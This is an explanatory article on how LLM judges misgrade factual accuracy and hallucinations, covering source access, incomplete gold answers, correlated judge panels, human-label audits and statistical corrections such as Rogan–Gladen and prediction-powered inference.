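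On LLM-AggreFact, three judges without the source had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. With the source, the same judges scored 77.5% to 79.5%. Using a more expensive judge made far less difference than providing the source, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The large effect of the source makes sense, because judging faithfulness means comparing a text with its source.

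A bare judge may do better on factuality because it can sometimes recognise an error from memory. Judges can also be too agreeable. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 LLMs judged feedback on code. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Developers can measure over-crediting by grading the same labelled outputs with and without the gold answer and comparing the judge's specificity in each case. Including questions that the judge itself answers incorrectly also lets them check whether it accepts the same wrong answers from another model.

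These errors matter more when a system acts on the verdicts. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the source, and the final answers were worse than the originals.

Extra material doesn't always help, though. Kumar and colleagues measured a judge's precision on news summaries, meaning the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error. Giving the judge the article improved precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. Giving it only the reference worked no better than giving it neither. A likely reason is that an article has many acceptable summaries, and the judge treated some differences from the reference as mistakes. A reference did help for questions with a single answer.

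Developers also don't have to give the judge the whole source if they can find the relevant part. With only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims, the judge caught 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. But a plausible but irrelevant document of the same length increased the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

### An incomplete gold answer

Gold answers create the opposite problem when they leave out other correct answers, as when a judge given only "Neil Armstrong" rejects "Buzz Aldrin". They may also be out of date or wrong.

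In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people fact-check answers from EVOUNA, a collection of older systems' answers to trivia and search questions, without seeing the gold answers. They estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA were correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. A match with a gold answer is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

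LLM judges have the same weakness if they see only the list. A judge that returned only "correct" or "incorrect" rejected about 20% of correct answers and accepted about 3% of wrong ones. At those error rates, a model that is right 80% of the time would score only about 65%.

Feng and colleagues address this with a grader called FactForm, which accepts an answer that matches the list and checks any other answer against facts from Wikipedia. It writes its searches from the question alone, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence the evidence it finds. On a scale from 0 to 1, FactForm's average error on correct answers was 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the simple judge. Its error on wrong answers was higher, 0.07 compared with 0.03, but the average of the two still fell from 0.112 to 0.077. Someone who mainly wants to avoid passing hallucinations might reasonably prefer the simple judge.

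Excluding answers that a judge can't decide on may also bias the results. In Feng and colleagues' development data, 79% to 89% of the answers that judges marked "cannot judge" were correct. Dropping them would therefore lower a model's measured accuracy if a smaller share of its remaining answers were correct.

Faulty grades can also lead developers to make bad decisions. In a pilot, Feng and colleagues used exact match to choose rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence. The system would give only answers with an adjusted confidence of at least 0.8. Compared with using the original confidence, these rules withheld another 57 correct answers per 100 while blocking only 8 more wrong ones. Exact match had marked many correct answers wrong, so the chosen rules lowered confidence in them. The effect was much smaller on a second set of questions, where the overall difference could have been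 due to chance.

Complete lists of accepted answers are especially hard to write when questions come from many languages and cultures. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,191 riddles from native speakers in 62 communities. In one riddle from Luxembourg, the solver must name "the black party". The gold answer is "CSV", the abbreviation for the Christian Social People's Party, so exact match would reject the party's full name. Across the benchmark, exact match rejected many valid answers and changed the models' ranking.

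A developer can check the judge with little effort by having people review some of the answers it rejected. These reviewers should look up the facts themselves before they see the gold answer, because otherwise they may repeat its omissions. The developer can add the valid answers they find to the list of accepted answers, and should then regrade every model, not only the one whose answers they reviewed.

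### What happens to hallucination rates and rankings

Balanced accuracy can hide all of these errors. In Godbole and Jia's tests, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B had similar average balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%) but often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia measured overlap as the number of claims both scorers flagged divided by the number at least one flagged. The overlap was below 50% on 5 of 14 datasets (they split one of the original 11 into four) and below 65% on 9. If two scorers each flag 100 claims and share 60 of them, the overlap is 60 / 140, or 43%. A developer who read only one scorer's flags to learn what kinds of mistakes a model makes could miss some of them.

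The scorers also misestimated how often systems hallucinated. On a set of summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one system's share of unsupported claims by 12.9 percentage points. For whole responses, the worst underestimate was 29.8 points. The gap is wider for responses because one unsupported claim fails the whole response. For example, if each response has three independent claims and 15% of claims are unsupported, the true share of failed responses is 1 − 0.85³, or 38.6%. A judge that reports only 5% of claims as unsupported would report 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of responses as failed, so a 10-point error in the claim rate produces a 24-point error in the response rate.

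Another scorer, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, had the same balanced accuracy as GPT-4 Turbo on those summaries but overestimated the error rate. Godbole and Jia used both scorers to estimate how much room for improvement the dataset offered. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate was 12.3 points too low, which made the task look closer to solved than it was, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa's was 11.2 points too high.

An error that is the same for every system distorts comparisons less, but the errors sometimes differed between systems. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models and only 0.8 points for large ones, which would exaggerate the large models' advantage by 6.5 points.

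Godbole and Jia report that GPT-4 Turbo ordered 26% of system pairs incorrectly and Bespoke-7B 20%, averaged over eight datasets. They counted a pair as incorrect if the scorer found a statistically significant difference where the human labels didn't, or missed one that the labels did show. When people found one system significantly better, no scorer found the other significantly better, which makes the error rates less alarming than they first appear. However, the datasets had at most six systems each and few outputs per system, so most pairs were too close to separate and there were few opportunities for a clear reversal.

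These scorers are old, and newer judges may be more consistent. The judges Kumar and colleagues tested in October 2026 scored only slightly higher on LLM-AggreFact, at 77.5% to 79.5%, although the two papers may have used different samples of claims. Similar accuracy doesn't show whether the newer judges flag the same claims as one another, so someone would have to repeat the overlap test to find out.

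### Panels of judges

Combining several judges is a common remedy that works well when they make different mistakes. For example, a panel of models from several companies can dilute one judge's preference for text from its own model family, but it can't correct an error that most of its members make.

If the judges are too lenient, a majority vote can catch fewer invalid outputs than a single judge. Suppose five judges have the error rates that AICET found, each catching 25% of invalid outputs, and their errors are independent. At least three of them would flag an invalid output only about 10% of the time. If a single objection were enough to fail an output, the panel would catch 76% of invalid outputs but also reject about 18% of valid ones. The developer needs human labels to measure the judges' error rates and choose the voting rule accordingly.

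In practice, different judges' errors aren't independent. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no reasoning. Despite this difference in design, on the errors in which Jev was most confident, the LLM judges repeated its wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive LLMs repeated the errors too.

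Much of this test concerned the quality of essays, conversations and chatbot replies, so it may overstate how often judges share factual errors. The human labels could also explain some of the shared errors, because all the judges would seem to make the same mistake if the raters followed conventions that the instructions didn't mention. Still, it is risky to assume that models from different companies make independent errors. This makes the FACTS panel, which ranked models in the same order as a single judge, weaker evidence of accuracy.

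A standard formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of a panel. If n judges have errors of similar size and every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, averaging their scores reduces error variance as much as this number of independent judges would:

Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. More judges could not raise it above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

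*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges with highly correlated outputs, so that several similar models don't outvote a different one. This makes sense if the correlation comes from shared mistakes, but two perfect judges would also agree on everything. Agreement alone doesn't distinguish them from two judges with the same bias, so developers need some human labels to measure whether the errors are correlated.

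*CulturalRiddles* used much more human labelling. Native speakers labelled 68,067 different answers, which covered 59% of the 170,520 responses from 28 model setups. Rules and two LLM judges, which Nguyen, Hu and colleagues had checked against people, scored most of the rest. Few developers could afford this much labelling. A smaller project can use disagreements between judges to choose outputs for people to read, but people also need to read some outputs on which the judges agree, to find the errors that the judges share.

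### Auditing a judge

Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

1. Grade the same outputs several times. Large changes in the scores suggest that the instructions are ambiguous.
2. Compare the verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure such as Cohen's kappa.
3. Use several judges. Each should grade one quality, such as accuracy or tone, and at least two different models should grade each output.

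Scoring each quality separately seems useful for factual grading, because good writing is then less likely to raise the accuracy score. Google also suggests that comparing judge models can reveal a decline in grading quality without immediate human review. That would work if only one judge changed, but it wouldn't catch mistakes the judges share. Stable scores don't guarantee accuracy either, as Qwen's position bias shows. Comparing the judges' scores with human scores is the only part of the guidance that can detect an error every judge makes every time.

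Norman and colleagues propose a more specific protocol that also calls for chance-corrected agreement. It adds at least three repeated runs, a test in both answer orders, and at least two benchmarks, including one based on preferences and one on correctness. The repeated runs must not reuse stored responses, or the judge will look perfectly stable. They advise checking that a judge with reliability above 0.95 also has position bias below 0.10 before calling it reliable. The answer-order test has little value for a judge that grades single outputs, so the edited claims and the review of rejected answers should replace it.

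*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for testing judges, released through the research organisation RAND. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a statistical framework based on Bayesian regression that can estimate several effects at once, which is useful when biases overlap. For example, if a judge's own model family writes longer answers, a preference for length can look like self-preference. A regression can separate the two if the data include enough short answers from that family and long answers from others.

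A developer with little time should first test for the errors that could change the decision at hand. When the decision is between two chatbots, these are errors caused by answer order, formatting and self-preference. A developer who is reporting a hallucination rate should first confirm that the judge receives the right evidence, and have people check some outputs that it passed and some that it rejected. The tests with the edited outputs come next, because they can help explain the errors that people find.

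## Labelling a sample by hand and checking the judge against it

To find out how far a judge's scores are from the grades people would give, a developer needs people to grade some of the same outputs. It makes sense to do this in the following order:

1. Write the labelling rule, including what labellers should check each output against and how they should treat borderline cases.
2. Draw a sample from the outputs that the judge will score.
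3. Set part of the sample aside for improving the judge's prompt, and keep the rest for testing.
4. Have at least two people with the necessary expertise label each output independently, without seeing the judge's verdict.
5. Save these first labels, then settle the disagreements by discussion or a majority vote.
6. Run the final version of the judge on the test outputs and count the four combinations of human and judge verdicts.

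### The labelling rule and the labellers

Careful people can grade the same answer differently because some are stricter than others. In *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026), three medical students judged whether a model's answers about patient records matched the gold answers. Their agreement on 100 answers was low (kappa 0.287), mainly because one student, a first-year, was stricter than the other two. *Med-HEAL* lists as an error an answer that named two of the four drugs a patient went home with. Some people would call that answer incomplete but correct, so the labelling rule has to specify how to grade partial answers. A quick way to find gaps in the rule is to have everyone label about 20 outputs, compare the results and rewrite the rule before starting on the real sample.

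How much expertise labellers need depends on what they can check answers against. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about fire-safety law that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. Two team members without specialist legal training graded a model's answers and reached a kappa of 0.88, because they could consult the agency's official replies and the relevant laws. Without the official replies, they would probably have needed a specialist.

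The developer should hide from labellers both the judge's verdict and which model wrote each output. Labellers who see the verdict may defer to it, which would inflate their agreement with the judge. Each labeller's first labels are worth saving because labels revised after a discussion are no longer independent, as in the SummEval experts' second round.

### Drawing the sample

A judge's error rates can change with the topic and the model, so the sample should come from the outputs the developer wants to score. A simple random sample works well unless errors are rare. If 10% of outputs are wrong, 200 labels will include only about 20 wrong outputs, and an estimated specificity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

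One solution is to label a larger share of the outputs that the judge rejected, but then the developer has to weight the results. Suppose a judge passes 900 of 1,000 outputs, and people label 100 of the passes and all 100 rejections. They find 5 wrong outputs among the passes and 40 correct ones among the rejections.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from the 200 labels | 95 / 135 = 70% | 60 / 65 = 92% |
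| With each labelled pass counted nine times | 855 / 895 = 96% | 60 / 105 = 57% |

The second row is right, because each labelled pass stands for nine outputs. The unweighted figures make a lenient judge look strict.

Planting errors in good outputs helps test particular weaknesses, but it doesn't replace human labels. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, audited a private project that turned synthetic spoken reports from Japanese care work into written notes, some with planted errors. In the 22 notes that had been reviewed, human reviewers confirmed 22 planted errors, rejected 9 and added 79 problems of their own. So by the reviewers' standards, 29% of the planted errors they checked weren't errors. The software had stored the planted errors under a name meant for a judge's output, and its formulas would have reported a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.22, which look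 like a judge's results even though the records for these notes contained no judge output.

Chang and Zhu also want developers to test the judge on different outputs from those used to adjust its prompt. If a developer tries ten prompts on the same 100 outputs and keeps the one whose scores best match the human labels, part of its lead will be luck. Testing the prompts again on new outputs will show how much.

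### Why high agreement can hide a wrong score

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still get the score wrong, as happened with the legal questions. Chae and colleagues used GPT-4o both to answer the questions and to grade the answers against the agency's replies. The table compares GPT-4o's grades with people's.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 61.2% | 10.8% | 72.0% |
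| People: incorrect | 0.9% | 27.1% | 28.0% |
| Total | 62.1% | 37.9% | 100% |

The judge and the people agreed on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of answers. Sensitivity is 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85 and specificity is 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.97. Agreement by chance would be 0.72 × 0.621 + 0.28 × 0.379, or about 55%, so kappa is:

(0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.74

All of these numbers look respectable. But the judge puts the model's accuracy at 62.1%, while people put it at 72.0%.

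This is because the two kinds of error add up in the share of disagreements (10.8 + 0.9 = 11.7 points) but partly cancel in the score, leaving a gap of 10.8 − 0.9 = 9.9 points. If the same total had been split evenly between the two kinds, the agreement would have been the same and the score would have been exactly right.

Kappa doesn't show the gap either. In *Med-HEAL*, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the students' majority vote on 94 of 100 answers. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.75, almost the same as for the legal questions. But the judge passed 85 answers and the students passed 87, a gap of only 2 points.

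Agreement also depends on which model wrote the answers. Suppose the legal judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity for other models:

| Accuracy according to people | Agreement | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 27.8% |
| 72% | 88% | 62.1% |
| 90% | 86% | 76.8% |

A developer who checked the judge only on the weakest model would find 93% agreement and a small gap, but would then underrate the strongest model by 13 points.

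Chae and colleagues give two explanations for the judge's strictness. One is that it rejected answers that were factually consistent but underspecified. The other is that it mostly rejected answers with more detail than a short gold answer. Either way, the prompt seems to be part of the problem, because its criteria for accepting an answer were that it be correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", with no rule for extra or missing details. A developer could add such a rule and then test the judge on new answers.

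An earlier paper found the same problem on much easier material. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), whose paper is also called *Judging the Judges* but is separate from Soumik's, had nine models answer 400 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. People hardly disagreed about these answers. In a check of 1,200 of them, three labellers matched their own majority vote 98.5% of the time on average, so unclear questions can't explain much of the judges' errors. Even so, some judges with more than 90% agreement gave scores over 10 points away from the human ones, and the best judges were up to 5 points off. (The gap on a single set of answers can't exceed the share of disagreements, so the agreement figures are presumably averages over several models.)

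Weak judges could still rank the models. A rule that only checked whether an answer contained the gold answer had a rank correlation of 0.99 with human judges, although its chance-corrected agreement with them was only 0.64. The rule made similar errors for every model. The nine models also ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so they were easier to rank than models of similar ability.

Raw agreement overstates a judge's quality most when chance agreement is high. Norman and colleagues found that their 21 judges' raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than their kappa, so 85% agreement meant a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to balanced labels, but it seems to come from unbalanced ones, because these figures imply chance agreement of about 71%, which is only possible if one label is much more common than the others.

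### A typical check

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula et al., 2026) gives a typical example of checking a judge. Its aim was to detect wrong citations from a model's internal activity, which required labels for hundreds of citations. Llama 3.1 70B labelled them by deciding whether each cited document supported the claim. Changing the temperature altered fewer than 1.5% of its labels. Two people then independently assessed 100 randomly chosen verdicts, 50 for each of two models. The average kappa was 0.71 between the two people and 0.68 between the judge and the people.

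This check rightly used a random sample, two assessors and a narrow question. But kappa doesn't show whether the judge accepted bad citations or rejected good ones, which matters because the detector learned from the judge's labels. The judge also marked only 107 of the larger model's 572 citations as hallucinated, so a random 50 would include only about nine. A small table counting each of the four combinations of judge and human label would let readers work out both error rates.

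### The alternative annotator test

A developer who has all four counts still needs to decide whether the judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with the labellers instead of setting a pass mark. Their test checks whether the judge matches the group about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three labellers and usually 50 to 100 outputs. With labellers A, B and C, it works like this:

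1. Leave out A.
2. For each output, find the share of the remaining labellers who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with A.
3. Find the share of outputs on which the judge does at least as well as A, and the share on which A does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from A's share, because the judge costs less than a person. Then use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what is left.
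5. Do the same for B and C, and adjust the results for the number of tests.
6. Pass the judge if it beats at least half of the labellers. With three labellers, it has to beat two.

Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for expert labellers, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose the judge and A tie on 80 of 100 outputs, the judge does better on 8 and A does better on 12. The judge's share is 0.88 and A's is 0.92. With an ε of 0.2, the judge beats A (p is about 0.0003), but with an ε of 0.1, it doesn't (p is about 0.09). So the result can depend on ε, and the judge gets the largest ε against experts. This makes sense because experts are expensive, but when a missed hallucination could hurt someone, a smaller ε seems wiser.

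Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, with tasks that ranged from rating restaurant reviews to describing skin lesions. They used six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a plain prompt, at least one LLM passed on each of eight datasets, all but MT-Bench and SummEval. When four labelled examples were added to the prompt, two LLMs passed on SummEval, which brought the total to nine. Having the LLM reason step by step made the results worse in 45% of cases. Passing on one part of a task also didn't guarantee passing on another. All the LLMs tested on skin lesions passed on colour, but they struggled with shape.

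When Calderon and colleagues tested SummEval's four qualities separately, Mistral 7B passed on consistency, which measures faithfulness, and did far better than the stronger LLMs. The experts had given the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral's scores were similarly lopsided, while the other LLMs gave the top score only about 30% of the time. But a judge that gave every summary the top score would also match the experts on most of them, which is a weakness of the test when the aim is to detect hallucinations. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight. Reporting specificity alongside the test result would also help identify such a judge.

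The original test needs the same people to label many of the outputs, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each output, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares how well the three labels agree before and after the swap. It repeats this on many random resamples of the outputs. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%.

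With a step-by-step prompt, 18 LLMs passed in 71 of 201 LLM-dataset pairings. The number rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each LLM's best result from up to five prompting methods. They picked the best method on the same data, so some of the increase may be luck. The dataset mattered more than the LLM. Every judge passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. For judges that passed with 300 outputs, about 100 were often enough.

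One of the datasets, a collection of small photographs, also had reference labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's decisions. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when the labellers are reliable, as these were (they were right 94% of the time). But if the labellers and the judge make the same mistakes, neither version of the test can detect them. With very inconsistent labellers, even random answers can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if agreement between people is at least 0.2 on a scale like kappa's.

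### Showing the judge human labels

Human labels can also make the judge better. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaithJudge, a judge that is given other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. If several models misrepresent the same sentence, the judge has an example of the error when it checks the new summary.

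They tested it on FaithBench, which contains 75 articles, each summarised by ten different LLMs. To make the set difficult, its developers chose articles on which automatic detectors disagreed. For each summary, the judge was given the labels for the other nine summaries of the same article. The table compares the judge's balanced accuracy with the best result that the same LLM achieved without labelled examples.

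| LLM | Without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

These are large gains for all but the smallest model. A majority vote of three LLMs, each given the labelled examples, scored 80.7%, worse than o3-mini alone.

The method works only for articles that already have labelled summaries. That is fine for a leaderboard that gives every new model the same articles, but it doesn't help a company whose documents change every day. The better judge still needs checking. People found 34% of the test summaries free of hallucinations, while FaithJudge with o3-mini passed 42%.

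### When labellers make mistakes or disagree

Errors in the human labels can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct and the labellers get 5% of each group wrong. They will mark 140 outputs as incorrect, made up of 95 wrong ones and 45 correct ones. A perfect judge would reject only the 95 wrong ones among these, so its specificity would appear to be 95 / 140, or 68%. It would agree with the labellers on only 95% of all outputs.

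Rechecking the outputs on which the judge and the labellers disagree would fix many of these errors. But rechecking only those outputs will miss cases in which both are wrong, making the judge look better than it is. A fairer check also includes some outputs on which they agree, without telling the reviewers which are which.

Agreement between labellers is therefore a useful benchmark for the judge. The judge in *FACTUM* agreed with the two assessors almost as well as they agreed with each other, so a better judge might not have scored much higher against their labels. On TriviaQA, people were nearly unanimous and the best judge was still 8 points behind them after correcting for chance, so there was room for improvement.

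A judge can also be closer to the consensus than any individual labeller. In *Med-HEAL*, the three students matched their majority vote on 89, 87 and 80 of the 100 answers, while GPT-4o matched it on 94. The students had an advantage because their own votes counted towards the majority. On a larger scale, Omar and colleagues found that replacing a person's label with the judge's increased the group's agreement in 49 of the 71 pairings in which a judge passed.

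The *Med-HEAL* result is weaker than it looks, though. Each time the students split, one of them was outvoted, so they must have disagreed on 11 + 13 + 20 = 44 of the 100 answers. The majority vote called only 13 answers wrong, and GPT-4o rejected 11 of them. That puts its specificity at 85%, but with so few wrong answers the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 96%. It is also unclear how the sample was drawn. Liao and colleagues describe one in which the judge had passed 63% of the answers, but by their counts it passed 85 of the 100. The result gives some support for using GPT-4o in place of a single student, but it isn't conclusive evidence for dropping the panel.

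Some outputs have more than one defensible label, like the basketball sentence about a team's "frontcourt". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that labellers usually have to pick one verdict even when they find two reasonable. Suppose the labellers and the judge all think a claim could count as either supported or unsupported, but in such cases the labellers tend to pick "supported" and the judge tends to pick "unsupported". The check will then record an error even though they have the same view of the claim.

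Guerdan and colleagues recommend having labellers mark every verdict they find reasonable. They compared five commercial LLMs as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge that the usual method ranked best performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. Toxicity is more open to interpretation than whether a document contains a date, so the effect is probably smaller for factual grading. A developer could have labellers mark all reasonable verdicts on part of the sample to find out how often an item has more than one.

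Another option is to add verdicts for unclear cases, as FaithBench does. Its annotators could mark a hallucination as "unwanted", as "benign" if it was true but missing from the article, or as "questionable". The majority label was "unwanted" for 396 of the 750 summaries, "benign" for 84 and "questionable" for 67. The hallucination rate is 53% if only the unwanted ones count, 64% if the benign ones also count, as they would under a strict faithfulness standard, and 73% if the questionable ones count too. That 20-point range comes entirely from the labelling rule and is twice the judge's error on the legal questions.

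## Correcting a judge's score with human labels

A developer can use human labels on a sample of outputs to correct the judge's overall score by estimating what the score would be if people had labelled every output. The correction doesn't change the judge's verdict on any single output, so it can't show which outputs are wrong.

### How a judge's errors shift the score

A judge passes some outputs rightly and some wrongly. On average, the share it passes is:

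Judged accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 30% of a model's outputs are correct, the judge rightly passes 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of all outputs and wrongly passes 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, so the measured accuracy is 48%, which is 18 points too high. For a model whose outputs are 95% correct, the measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 87%, which is 8 points too low.

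The score is right only when the wrong passes and wrong rejections cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this happens when the true accuracy equals:

(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

For this judge, the balance point is 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%. It overrates models below that level and underrates models above it. The legal judge that Chae and colleagues tested has a balance point of about 18%, so it would underrate almost any useful model.

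Grading more outputs doesn't correct the judge's bias. With 1,000 outputs, the usual 95% margin around the score of 48% is ±3 points, and with 100,000 it is ±0.3 points. Both ranges miss the true value of 30%, and the narrower one looks more convincing. When Lee and colleagues simulated this judge, the ordinary intervals around its raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of that accuracy.

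The judge's errors also shrink the measured differences between models. The two models above are 65 points apart, but their scores from the judge are 39 points apart, which is 0.6 of the true gap. That fraction is Youden's J (0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6). If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, J is the share of the true difference that remains in the scores. Unlike raw agreement, J doesn't depend on how many outputs are correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for choosing between judges, and treats J and balanced accuracy as equivalent for ranking them because J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

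### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Solving the equation for the true accuracy gives:

Corrected accuracy = (judged accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the judge above, a score of 48% becomes (0.48 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 30%, and 87% becomes 95%. If the legal judge passed 70% of a new model's answers, the corrected accuracy would be (0.70 + 0.968 − 1) / 0.818, or about 82%.

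The formula divides by J, so it breaks down for a judge that does no better than guessing. Even for a much better judge, dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. The formula can also give impossible results, such as −3% if the judge with a specificity of 0.7 passed only 28% of a model's outputs. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with 0. A slightly negative result can be due to chance, but a clearly negative one suggests that the judge's error rates don't apply to this model.

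In practice, the developer knows the error rates only from the labelled sample. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend therefore allows for chance in three places: the judge's score, its specificity and its sensitivity. With n judged outputs, and m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect outputs in the calibration set, the variance is approximately:

Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

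Here θ is the true accuracy, p is the judged accuracy, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Grading more outputs reduces only the first term of the variance. The published interval also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating each error rate, so a judge with no mistakes on 20 labelled outputs doesn't count as perfect. In simulations with 200 labels, these intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time.

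The same approach works for judges with more than two verdicts, but it needs more human labels. For a judge with four verdicts, like the one in AA-Omniscience, a developer has to estimate 12 separate error and success rates instead of two, and may have to merge rare verdicts first.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It counts each verdict as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, takes the judge's average on the unlabelled outputs, and adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on the labelled ones:

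PPI estimate = judge's average + average of (human label − judge's verdict)

If the judge passes 48% of the unlabelled outputs and is 18 points too generous on the labelled ones, the estimate is 30%.

The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and lets the judge adjust them:

PPI++ estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs − its pass rate on the labelled ones)

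If the judge passes a larger share of the unlabelled outputs than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample is probably slightly worse than average, so the estimate from the human labels should go up. The weight λ sets how far. With λ at 0, the formula leaves out the judge's scores, and with λ at 1 it is plain PPI. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is the same formula with λ equal to 1/J. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance.

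### One case, worked through

Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 grades 1,000 outputs. The developer draws another 200 at random from the same pool for people to label, and the judge grades those too.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| People: incorrect | 42 | 98 | 140 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

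If the judge also passes 48% of the 1,000 outputs, every method gives an estimate of 30%. The methods differ in how they react to chance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for any weight λ, where m is the number of labels:

Variance = θ(1 − θ)/m + λ² × p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m) − 2λ × θ(1 − θ) × J/m

The first term is the variance of the human labels alone. The second is the noise that the judge adds, and the third is what the developer gains because the judge's verdicts tend to go up and down with the human ones. In this case θ is 0.3, p is 0.48, J is 0.6, n is 1,000 and m is 200, so:

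Variance = 0.00105 + 0.00150λ² − 0.00126λ

This is smallest when λ = 0.00126 / (2 × 0.00150) = 0.42. The table gives the results for all four methods. Its fourth column shows how many labels would give the same margin without a judge, and its last column shows what the estimate would be if the judge had passed 500 of the 1,000 outputs instead of 480.

| Method | λ | 95% margin | Worth this many labels | Estimate with 500 passes |
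|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.42 | ±5.5 points | 268 | 30.8% |
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±6.4 points | 200 | 30.0% |
| Plain PPI | 1 | ±7.0 points | 163 | 32.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | ±10.9 points | 68 | 33.3% |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is much less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. It uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates and does not use the share of labelled outputs that were correct, which was 30%. A developer who chose it here would waste about two thirds of the labelling work.

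Plain PPI also does worse than the labels alone. The difference between the human label and the judge's verdict has a variance of 0.208 across outputs, almost as large as the variance of the human label itself (0.210). Subtracting the judge's verdict therefore removes almost no noise, and the 1,000 judged outputs add some.

Only PPI++ improves on using the labels alone, and it helps as much as 68 extra labels would. If writing, testing and running the judge's prompt takes longer than labelling 68 outputs, the developer would do better to label more outputs instead. A J of 0.6 isn't unusually low for a judge, so using a weak judge can easily save little or no work.

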